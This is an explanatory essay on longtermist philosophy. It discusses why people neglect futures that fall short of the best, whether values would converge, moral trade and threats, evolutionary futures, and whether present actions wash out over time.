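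Economists have since questioned what the result means. In a 2010 foreword to the study by Desvousges and colleagues, Kevin Boyle, one of the original researchers, pointed out that each person saw only one number. Shoppers can compare alternatives, but someone who reads only that 2,000 birds will die may not know whether that is a lot. Boyle noted that people were more sensitive to scale in some experiments that let them compare several options.

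In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) accepted that surveys can produce such results but argued that better design can generally prevent them. He pointed to more than 30 tests that had asked separate groups about different quantities. He suggested that respondents may treat a vaguely described project as a symbol of some larger cause, or doubt that it will achieve what the survey promises. Carson also re-examined a claim by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. From Kahneman's own graph, Carson estimated that they would pay about 50% more. That still seems a small increase for so many more lakes, but economic theory doesn't predict how much more people will pay for a larger amount of a good, only that they will pay more.

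Payments are also a poor measure of moral importance because people have limited money. Someone who would give $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to give $8,000 for 200,000 birds at the same rate. They might think the larger loss is a hundred times as bad but be unable to give that much. So although the bird study is good evidence that people's first answers can ignore scale, it only weakly supports the claim that they think scale is unimportant.

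Insensitivity to numbers could weaken people's reactions to dystopias too, since a trillion prisoners may not seem a thousand times as bad as a billion. But a description of a single prisoner is enough to make most people care, while the loss from a civilisation staying small lies almost entirely in the number of happy lives that never exist. Few people consider it urgent to create one more happy family on a distant planet, and the loss of a billion such families feels little different.

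### No event and no culprit

A civilisation could lose most of its possible value without an event like a coup, for which people can name the day and those responsible. One generation after another might put off settling space, or millions of customers might determine through their separate purchases what kinds of digital minds exist. Each decision could seem harmless, and nobody would have to intend the overall result.

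The evidence that this affects people's attention is indirect. Schubert and colleagues mention earlier research on the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging risks by how easily examples come to mind. This can lead people to neglect new or very rare dangers. Twentieth-century dictatorships are vivid examples of dystopia, but there is no famous example of a civilisation that lived happily and missed nearly everything it could have achieved. Schubert and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people do too little about climate change partly because its effects seem distant. If so, they may well pay even less attention to distant happiness that never occurs.

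### What people say about losing the future

The closest experiments concern extinction, which also prevents a good future from happening. Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes:

- There is no catastrophe.
- A catastrophe kills 80% of the world's population.
- A catastrophe kills everyone.

Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Someone concerned mainly with the deaths should choose the first difference, because it accounts for 80% of them, while someone concerned mainly with humanity's future should choose the second, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing them all.

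The main experiment randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. The researchers repeated it with 855 Americans and used two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table shows the percentage who thought the second difference was greater, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
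| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | – |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors have a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

In the last version, participants read that if humanity survived, even after losing 80% of its population, it would eventually enjoy a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or sadness. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences, but care about the quality of the future when someone draws attention to it. The results for zebras and sterilisation support the first part of this explanation, although the American result for sterilisation did not differ significantly from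 the result for the basic question.

The wording may have exaggerated the effect. The reminder more or less told participants what to think about. The version with the extremely good future also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some participants may have been reacting to that loss instead.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that people's priorities are harder to change. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. But when another sample ranked reducing this risk against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. As with the birds, people may answer differently when they have something to compare.

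They also asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. One group first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Their median answer about extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group, so the comparison apparently made people more aware of how much was at stake. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when they had to divide limited resources between extinction and present problems. In a separate experiment, a short course on weighing probabilities against stakes didn't change people's priorities either.

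Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed. They acknowledge that participants might care more about people who are alive now, but they did not examine this possibility closely. Neither they nor Schubert and colleagues asked anyone to compare a good future with a much better one. The extremely good future in the 2019 study resembles common-sense utopia, so participants who wanted to protect it may have thought that nothing important was missing from it.

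### Wrongs that seemed normal

History gives people reason to distrust the feeling that nothing is badly wrong. Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that modern Western society is probably guilty of a moral catastrophe it hasn't recognised, which he defines as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility.

His first argument is that nearly every earlier society had such a blind spot. The Romans prided themselves on being more civilised than the "barbarians" because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. They had made real progress but couldn't see how much more was needed. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that the present generation is the first to get everything right.

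His second argument is that a society can go wrong in many different ways. Suppose we are 95% sure that each of 15 practices is not a moral catastrophe, and that the 15 judgements are independent. The chance that we are right about all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

At least one practice is then more likely than not to be a catastrophe. Williams considers this figure conservative, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. For example, a society might punish criminals much too harshly or too leniently, but not both. If all 15 mistakes excluded each other, the chance that we were making one of them would be 15 × 5% = 75%. But if they all depended on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as low as 5%.

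Moorhouse and MacAskill use "moral catastrophe" more broadly, for any sufficiently large loss of value, whether or not anyone has done wrong. They list several present-day outlooks that imply the world is already in one. From a pro-life perspective, the catastrophe is the more than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans, who care equally about people in every country, can point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases. Environmentalists can point to the destruction of ecosystems, and socialists to extreme inequality and alienated workers. Most religious views imply that the majority of people follow the wrong faith or none.

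These outlooks conflict, so the list can't show that any particular catastrophe is happening. The problems on it haven't gone unnoticed either, since each has campaigners. But the list makes it hard to argue that a society must be close to ideal because most of its members go about their lives as normal.

The inference from past wrongs to future shortfalls is less secure. Slavery had victims, and later generations could understand what it had done to them. A shortfall with no victims might escape notice for even longer, but it might also not be a moral mistake at all. We can't tell which is true from history, because there is no example of a society that came to regret failing to create a vast number of happy people.

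### Bias or sound judgement?

On some moral views, people's lack of concern about these shortfalls is entirely reasonable. If an outcome can be bad only when it is bad for somebody, empty galaxies give nobody a reason to complain. If value has a low ceiling, common-sense utopia would already be close to the best possible future. A psychological explanation of an intuition also doesn't refute it, just as an evolutionary explanation of why people hate pain doesn't show that pain isn't bad.

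One way to look for bias is to change the starting point. Someone who believes that a hundred billion lives are enough could imagine belonging to a flourishing civilisation of a thousand star systems that is about to shrink to one, without harm to anybody, because people will choose to have fewer children. If they would regret that change but don't mind a civilisation that never expands, they may be favouring whatever situation they start from.

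Another test is whether people apply their reasons consistently. Someone who says that uncreated people lose nothing should still object if existing digital minds have much narrower lives than they could have. If they are also untroubled by digital minds who are contented servants, the lack of complaints may be influencing them more than the principle they gave.

Sound judgements should also survive reflection and better information. In experiments by Schubert and colleagues, a simple reminder roughly doubled the proportion of people who thought extinction uniquely bad, and participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to think so. This suggests that many people had overlooked the future rather than considered it and decided it was unimportant. But half of the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed after the reminder, and a short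 questionnaire reveals little about what people would believe after years of thought.

The four explanations also differ in how clearly they involve bias. The lack of an event or a culprit doesn't affect how much value is lost, so it is a bad reason for indifference on almost any moral view. Comparing a future only with the present is also a mistake, because it doesn't show how much better things could be. Weak responses to scale are harder to assess, because some people may really believe that additional lives matter less and less. Whether it matters that people who are never created can't complain depends on population ethics, which psychology can't settle.

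Few people work on preventing these shortfalls. MacAskill writes that most people care much more about avoiding near-term catastrophe than about long-term flourishing, for both selfish and moral reasons. He thinks longtermists also neglect work on flourishing more than work on preventing catastrophe, partly because failures to flourish are often much subtler.

Some people may also set these futures aside because they consider them too unlikely. Michael Dickens wrote in *“Disappointing Futures” Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* that the subject had received almost no discussion, and that his friends who prioritized existential risk tended to dismiss such futures for this reason. For instance, they argued that wild animal suffering would not continue, because technology would let people end it and only a few people would need to care enough to do so.

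## Would future people find and choose the best?

Dickens's friends thought that a few people who cared enough could end the suffering of wild animals. The same hope applies to any other way the future could fall short of the best. A kind of future can be rare among possible futures and still be likely, if enough people want it and know how to bring it about. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a mostly-great future to a small island far out at sea. A drifting ship would almost certainly miss it, but a crew that agreed to go there and could navigate might reach it. So might a few sailors who took one of the boats while everyone else went elsewhere.

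The crew's agreement represents *moral convergence*, in which most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. The boat represents a bargain that lets a minority pursue the best future with part of the world's resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is unlikely and are more hopeful about the bargain.

### Wanting whatever is best

Suppose Alice and Ben both give money to fight poverty. Alice only wants to fight poverty, so she wouldn't change her giving if she learned that another cause did more good. Ben wants to do whatever does the most good, so he would switch causes and, unlike Alice, has a reason to investigate which causes are best. Philosophers say that Alice aims at the good *de re* ("of the thing") and that Ben aims at it *de dicto* ("of what is said").

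Ben's motive has a poor reputation in philosophy. Critics call it a kind of fetish, because a good person seems to help a friend for the friend's sake, without first asking whether helping is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if the target is narrow, society is unlikely to hit it when hardly anyone is aiming for it. Alice's motive works well while the world's problems are obvious. Once poverty is gone, it gives her no reason to ask whether the rich and peaceful society around her is only a tenth as good as it could be.

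Many people expect convergence anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that a surprising number of people think even a world with a single ruler would have quite a good chance of becoming near-best, because they expect the ruler to eventually work out what is best and do it. Some of them don't believe in objective moral facts. If those who expect convergence are right, most surviving civilisations would end up with much the same future, which is one of the defences of Dichotomy that *Beyond Existential Risk* considers.

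### Present agreement and past progress

People with very different outlooks already agree about a great deal. Nearly everyone values health, prosperity and the freedom to run their own life. Many apparent moral disputes are about facts. For example, two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently. If most disagreements are like this, humanity may already share its basic values, and better information would settle the remaining disagreements.

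But health and money help with almost any aim, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what people ultimately want. As with the rival accounts of wellbeing, this agreement could end once people can design new minds. People also have practical reasons to adopt the views of those around them. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put intense pressure on the Church. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

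People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the average distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so reflecting ten thousand times as long would leave them a hundred times as far apart. This assumes that good arguments don't draw people towards any particular view. If the best arguments favour one view, people will tend to move towards it, so the model shows how views could diverge but gives little reason to think they will.

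Moral progress is another reason for hope. Over the past few centuries, most societies have turned against slavery and accepted that women should have equal rights. Democracy is now so widely respected that most dictatorships claim to be democratic. If people's values improved because they became wiser and better educated, more wisdom and education could improve them further.

One difficulty is that people judge this history by the values it gave them. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand along a beach at sunset. Each sees a line of light on the water pointing straight at them, and might marvel at their luck in standing in exactly the right place. People in any century could likewise marvel at their luck in having the right values.

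The trend may also have causes that won't last. Liberal values might have spread because liberal countries won the major wars, or because they suit industrial economies that need educated workers. An economy that no longer needed human labour might favour different values. The trend may not be general, either. Forethought's essay cites research by Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev which found that, over the last 40 years, attitudes to matters such as divorce and homosexuality became more permissive in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, but stayed the same or became less permissive in Africa and Asia. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't vetted this research.

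By some standards, society has also regressed. If American women had kept having at least four children each, as they did until the late nineteenth century, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian could regard the absence of those extra people as an enormous loss. Much past progress also depended on protests by the victims, and neither chickens nor people who are never created can protest.

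In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's post, a reader called OscarD defended a more hopeful explanation of progress, in which most people may do only what polite society requires, but the few who sincerely look for moral truth could influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse answered that this works only if better views are also more persuasive, and that worse ones might spread more easily. OscarD replied that even if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated, the truth-seekers would still provide some push in the right direction. That seems correct, but a weak push takes a long time to work, and the most important decisions might be made before then.

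### Better advice

Advanced AI could speed up reflection enormously. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that even the most celebrated philosophers may be barely able to do philosophy. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and point out bad reasoning. They could also run billions of simulations for each person, showing what that person would believe after reflecting for millions of years from different starting points. If most moral disagreement comes from errors, little of it might remain after this kind of reflection.

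Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human, but they are unsure whether people will ask for its conclusions and act on them. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them pursue it. Other people might instruct their AI advisers to assume that a particular religion is true or that human interests matter most.

Even someone with an open mind might ignore what they would conclude after long reflection. If you were about to buy your partner a birthday present, and suspected that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy the present. Your wiser self could try to explain, but a short explanation may not persuade you if the argument takes millions of years to appreciate. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy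 to a Sumerian priest.

### Abundance

The argument from abundance requires much less of people. They don't have to become better, only richer. Let x be the amount that someone spends on themselves and y the amount they spend on altruistic aims, and suppose that their satisfaction is

U = f(x) + y

The function f rises more and more slowly, because a second house adds less to a person's life than the first. Altruistic spending doesn't have these diminishing returns, since saving a thousand lives is ten times as good as saving a hundred. The person therefore spends money on themselves until giving away the next dollar would bring more satisfaction, and then gives away the rest.

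For example, if money is measured in thousands of dollars and f(x) = 100 ln x, another unit of personal spending adds 100/x, which falls to 1 when x is 100. The person therefore keeps the first $100,000 of their income. They give away half of an income of $200,000 and 99.9% of an income of $100 million. Someone whose altruism was a tenth as strong would keep the first $1 million, but would give away 99% of $100 million. If AI makes people millions of times richer, even very weak altruism could determine how nearly all the world's resources are used.

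The weak point is the assumption that only altruism keeps its appeal as spending grows. Some people might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Some might want a larger work of art than their rival's, however large that is. For people like these, f never flattens enough for altruism to outweigh self-interest. Others might spend their fortunes on unselfish but badly mistaken aims, such as building shrines to a god who doesn't exist.

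Moorhouse and MacAskill test the argument on the richest people alive. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. If their investments earn 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without becoming poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The $50 billion is a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth.

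This is only weak evidence against the argument. Billionaires reinvest most of their income, and Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that giving makes up perhaps 20–50% of what they spend. Some may also be saving to give more later. Still, vast wealth hasn't yet led most of its owners to give nearly all of it away. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that abundance will probably increase the share of resources that goes to altruistic aims, but they doubt that most resources will go to such aims or that altruists will agree with one another.

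### Patience

Altruists might also gain ground by saving more than other people. Someone who cares about future generations as much as the present one has less reason to spend now, and may also choose to have more children. Suppose that patient altruists own 1% of the world's wealth, and that the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's rises by 1% a year. They would own half of everything after

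ln 99 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 460 years

This process wouldn't require anyone to change their mind. But a patient person could just as easily be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology, and the process would favor them too. It could also be too slow. If people divide up space within a century or two, the altruists in this example would still own less than a tenth of the world's wealth by then.

### Whether or not there are moral facts

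Moorhouse and MacAskill also have a general argument against convergence, which considers moral realism and its denial in turn.

If there are objective moral facts, people who reason well may come to hold the same moral beliefs. But the facts could be very strange and far from what anyone now wants. People might then ignore the truth or avoid learning it, as in the earlier objection to Dichotomy. If *externalists* about moral judgement are right, a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it, so the truth would be easy to ignore. If *internalists* are right, a moral belief always brings some motivation, so people who like their lives as they are have a reason to avoid learning the truth.

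If there are no such facts, the most natural alternative is that the best future for each person is the one they would prefer after ideal reflection. People would then be more likely to be motivated to pursue what they judge best, but there would no longer be the same reason to expect them to agree on what that is. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical systems produce it most efficiently and which of countless possible experiences is best. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that satisfying a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. The two utilitarians would also have to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust their intuitions and how far to let their values change. If the best experiences are far better than all the others, a small disagreement could leave each of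 them without most of the value they wanted.

This part of the argument depends on a narrow target. Someone who mainly wants other people to get what they want doesn't need everyone to converge. Several readers expected to feel that way after reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such feelings would survive so much change. They compare these readers to a six-year-old who is sure a classmate will be their best friend forever.

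A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a different reason to expect agreement among people like Ben, who want to do whatever is best. They are uncertain what that is, so each has reason to treat the others' evidence as relevant. *Agreement theorems* in probability theory suggest that when they pool their information, their degrees of belief in each moral theory should converge. The argument doesn't apply to people like Alice. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing evidence won't settle their dispute.

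The best-known agreement theorem, which the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976, assumes that people begin with the same probabilities, and in ethics they often don't. Suppose one person gives a theory a 50% chance of being true and another gives it 1%. Both then hear an argument that they think is ten times as likely to come up if the theory is true as if it is false. Their confidence rises to 91% and 9%. If they thought the argument was ten thousand times as likely, they would nearly agree, at 99.99% and 99%. But people who disagree about ethics also disagree about how much an intuition or a simple theory counts as evidence, so they might not update in the same direction. And if there are no moral facts, two people who each want "what is best" may be looking for different things. The commenter's argument is a good reason to expect sincere people to agree more than they do now, but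 a weaker reason to expect agreement on every detail that matters.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think doubts about convergence justify grabbing power, even if you can't rely on anyone else to share your values. In their example, someone starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold over a lifetime. If values never converge, this improves the future by about a millionth of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. If values converge widely and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best, making survival more likely by one part in 100,000 gains just as much. MacAskill thinks a dedicated person can raise the odds of survival by more than that.

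In the comparison, a future under one's own control has the same value as the best future in a world where values converge. MacAskill says he would care less about how the cosmos turned out if values never converged. The same forum commenter found this kind of reasoning suspicious, because a person can deny that there are moral facts and still care about the poor as much as before.

### Moral trade

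Even if only a minority ever adopts the best values, that minority might still achieve most of what it wants through *moral trade*, an exchange between people with different moral views that each side thinks makes the world better. For example, if Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering.

Much larger trades may be possible in space. Suppose 99% of people believe that a common-sense utopia across the Milky Way would achieve nearly everything worth achieving, while 1% accept the total view and want as many flourishing lives as possible. If the groups divided resources in proportion to their numbers, the minority would get 1% of the value it hoped for. They could instead agree that the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach. The majority would then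 get almost everything it wants, and the minority would lose only about one part in 20 billion of the value it hoped for.

The minority could offer its share of the Milky Way, which the majority values far more than distant galaxies. Groups may also differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they will accept. Someone who wants benefits for people now alive could sell claims on the distant future to someone who doesn't mind waiting. Sometimes two groups can use the same resources. If one values bliss and the other values wisdom, they can create people who have both. People who care about digital minds could also pay the minds' owners to treat them better, which might cost very little.

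Moorhouse and MacAskill think AI would make such bargains easier, because AI advisers could search for them constantly and with little effort, and AI systems might enforce contracts that neither side could break. They consider trade the most likely route to a mostly-great future if the target is narrow.

### Where trade fails

The galaxy bargain works because the majority has little use for distant galaxies. If two equal groups both have linear views and each considers the other's projects worthless, both want every galaxy. If they split the galaxies evenly, each gets 50% of the value it would get from having them all, and neither can gain a galaxy unless the other loses one. If some shared use of the galaxies were 80% as good as the best on both views, they could cooperate on it and each get 80% instead. But if each group's ideal is very specific, a compromise might be only 10% as good by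 either standard, and each group would do better pursuing its own ideal with its half.

People with similar values may therefore gain the least from trading with each other. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, neither wants to pay for the other's temples. Either could trade more profitably with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

Abundance could make this problem worse. Once people have the houses and holidays they want, their remaining desires may be for things they can never have enough of. Total utilitarians would then have to compete for galaxies with collectors and temple builders. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in N is altruistic, altruists will make up about 10/N of those with roughly linear preferences, or 10% if one person in a hundred is altruistic. If a linear view is correct, all the altruists hold it, and trade adds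 little, the future would then be worth about 0.1. An earlier bargain might go better, because people would still be easy to satisfy and wouldn't yet know which values they would hold after reflection.

Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources. Bob loses whether he pays or refuses. The damage depends on how many threats people carry out and how much weight bad things have. Suppose that 1% of all resources go to making the worst things possible and the rest go to the best:

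- With equal weights, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.
- If bads count ten times as much as goods, it is worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89.
- If they count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

MacAskill's own range for the extra weight that bad things deserve goes up to ten, so on his view a small number of threats would reduce the future's value but not ruin it. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion, because they might be less willing to threaten others in return. Banning threats would be hard because the law would have to distinguish extortion from cases such as a man asking a friend for money and truthfully saying he will be miserable without it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth. Other researchers publish little about them, partly because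 discussing threats could encourage people to make them.

The table gives their judgement of whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, depending on which view of value is correct.

| Correct view of value | If people carry out some threats | If something prevents threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, goods and bads are added jointly and have similar weight | Likely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, goods and bads are added jointly and bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
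| Value has a ceiling, goods and bads are added separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, with similar weights | Uncertain, probably unlikely | Probably unlikely |
| Linear, with bads weighing much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

They seem too optimistic about views that add goods and bads separately. By their own calculation, a large civilisation is spoiled on such a view if even one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bads. Cruelty and accidents could easily use that much, so preventing threats wouldn't be enough.

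Concentrated power is another obstacle, because a small ruling group may include nobody with the right values. OscarD pointed out that it may also include an unusually large proportion of such people, so the effect might cancel out on average. Whether it does depends on trade. Suppose that 1% of people have the right values, and that through trade they could achieve half the best feasible value with 1% of the world's power. If power is spread evenly, the future is worth 0.5. If one randomly chosen person rules, there is a 1% chance of a future worth 1, so the expected value is only 0.01. Without gains from trade, both arrangements would be worth 0.01. MacAskill replied that he had this argument in mind. People who seek power may also have worse values than average, which would make concentration worse still. But Moorhouse noted that more groups could mean more sources of terrible outcomes.

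### From less than 1% to between 5 and 10%

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that he expected a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 1% of the value it could. He later raised the figure to around 10% because of some of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after he and Moorhouse examined them more closely. He puts most of his hope in a minority with good values and the opportunity to trade, and he sets aside the possibility of astronomical suffering.

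These figures are based on MacAskill's judgement about whether there are moral facts, how many people would act on them, who would control resources and how often people would carry out threats, not on a calculation. The direction of the change is easier to defend than its size. If there is a 10% chance of a bargain that yields a future worth at least 0.5, the average surviving future is worth at least 0.05, unless some futures would be worse than extinction.

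An average of 0.07 could mean that every surviving future is worth 0.07, or that one in ten is worth 0.7 and the rest nothing. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argued that people who aim for the island, the best future, will probably miss it. He thought they might do better to improve the ship, by reforming institutions and moral habits so that society keeps moving towards better futures even if it never reaches the best one. The same reforms often serve both aims, since better institutions and moral habits also make the best future more likely. When the aims conflict, a small chance of the best future may be worth more. Adding one percentage point to the probability of a future worth 0.9 gains 0.009, while making an ordinary future twice as good might raise its value only from 0.001 to 0.002.

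### When nobody aims at the best

Good results can come about without anyone aiming for them. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. The world grew rich although hardly anyone was trying to enrich it. Similarly, if everyone pursued their own happiness and discovered the same wonderful experiences, the result might be close to the best on a hedonist view. But self-interest gives people little reason to create happy strangers, and it could lead them to create servants whose lives go poorly. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the best experiences may be so alien that nobody alive today could have them and remain the same person.

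Competition can also push the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen". Assadi calls this an *evolutionary future* in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. His main historical example is farming. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

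Digital minds could evolve much faster than biological ones, since people could copy and modify them easily. Competition might favour minds that concentrate better, whether because they love their work or because they are terrified of failing. In an extreme case that Bostrom has described, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete, and the economy keeps growing with nobody left to enjoy it.

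Competition to settle space could favour groups that use everything they have to expand, in which case near-universal agreement on values would make little difference. The arithmetic is the same as for patient altruists. Suppose that everyone agrees on what is best except one person in a million, who cares only about reproducing and claiming territory. If the ratio of that group's resources to everyone else's rises by 1% a year, the group will control half of all resources after about 1,400 years.

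People today often do things that put them at a disadvantage, which makes this danger easy to underestimate. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suggests two reasons why such freedom might not last. First, people are now far richer than they need to be to survive, but if growth ends and the population keeps rising, they may have little left to spend on anything else. Second, technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every inefficient practice, but competition will have more time to do so if progress slows.

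*The Choice Transition* argues that people already have some control over the long-term future, and that the obstacles to having more are a matter of degree. But today's world, with its nuclear weapons, social media and climate change, doesn't seem especially close to what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but harmful. Independent groups could coordinate, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them, without any outside authority to enforce the rules. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors, as the sea once protected hunter-gatherers on remote islands. If an evolutionary future is certain when all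 three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, chosen only for illustration, multiply to 21%. Assadi gives no estimate. He argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one condition will hold, but needn't be as confident about any single one. If each condition has a 78% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed, the minimum is only about 1%. But the true probability could be well above the minimum, because a world government might be able to control competition but fail to do so.

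Assadi leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be. The present world is largely a product of evolution and contains much that is good. But being good at spreading is different from being good. If the best futures are vastly better than ordinary ones, an evolutionary future could fall far short of the best even if these two properties matched fairly closely.

The remedies have dangers of their own. A world government could become a global tyranny, with no freer country to serve as an example or a rival. It might also hold competition back only temporarily. If it broke up into competing states after a million years, it would have lasted for a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

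## Would decisions made now last?

If a world government built a near-best society and then broke up after a million years, nearly all of the future could still lie ahead. Preventing a shortfall therefore requires improvements that last. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord compares lasting changes with temporary ones by drawing the future as a curve. The curve's height at any moment is the value humanity is producing per year, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. An action improves the future if it increases that area.

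The method works for any moral view on which a future's value is the sum of the separate values of its periods, such as the total view. It can't represent a view that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live.

### Four ways to change the curve

Suppose that humanity lasts another million years, and that the value it produces rises steadily from 1 unit a year to 9. The average is 5, so the whole future is worth 5 million units. Ord describes four idealised changes to such a curve:

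- An *advancement* moves the curve earlier. If humanity reaches every stage one year sooner, it swaps a year at today's level for a year at the final level, which adds 9 − 1 = 8 units.
- A *speed-up* compresses the curve. If everything happens 1% faster from now on, the future gains about 40,000 units.
- A *gain* raises the curve by a fixed amount. An extra 0.01 units every year adds 10,000.
- An *enhancement* raises the curve by a fixed percentage. If every year is 1% better, the future gains 50,000.

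The figures for the advancement and the speed-up depend on humanity ending on a fixed date, for example when the Sun burns out. If progress also brings the end closer, perhaps through a dangerous technology, both changes do harm. The advancement then results in a loss of 1 unit and the speed-up in a loss of about 50,000, because humanity goes through much the same stages in less time.

A shortfall is mostly a missing enhancement, a change that would make every year better by the same proportion. A civilisation that produces half as much value as it could each year loses half of its potential total value. Reducing the risk of extinction also scales the expected value of the future. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases it by 1.25%, as much as making every year 1.25% better.

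But Ord points out that an improvement counts as an enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. If people would have made the same 1% improvement 200 years later anyway, making it now adds only about 2 units instead of 50,000. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, suggest that AI could change humanity's trajectory by enabling a breakthrough such as the end of all disease. But if people would have ended disease a century later without AI, the benefit is only a century of better health.

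Improvements can also be lost. If the 1% improvement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disappearing each year, it is worth only about 10 units. Whether anyone today can prevent a shortfall depends on how small that yearly chance can be.

### The case for washing out

The effects of an action *wash out* by a certain date if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of any later time. There are plenty of historical reasons to expect effects to wash out. Rulers die, children reject their parents' values, and governments repeal the laws of earlier governments. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed it. Later generations can also correct mistakes, and they will probably know more than people do now.

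Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that nobody can justifiably expect anything they do now to have more than a negligible good influence a billion years ahead. Suppose that in each century there is an even chance that something cancels the effect of an action or makes it redundant. Over ten million centuries, the chance that the effect survives is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Schwitzgebel also tries much more generous assumptions. He grants a 1% chance that, if humanity survives the next 10,000 years, it will nearly eliminate existential risk and make good values permanent. After that, there is only a 1% chance per million years that the benefit disappears. The chance that it lasts a billion years is still

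0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000004

Schwitzgebel also doubts that people can tell which actions would help. To show how easy it is to invent a story about the far future, he imagines a nuclear war that has a 5% chance of destroying humanity but frightens the survivors into being more careful. If their caution cuts existential risk from 2% to 1.9% per century, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years rises from 13.3% to 14.0%, even counting the risk from the war itself. He doesn't recommend nuclear war, but he thinks nobody has a good way to decide between this story and more familiar ones.

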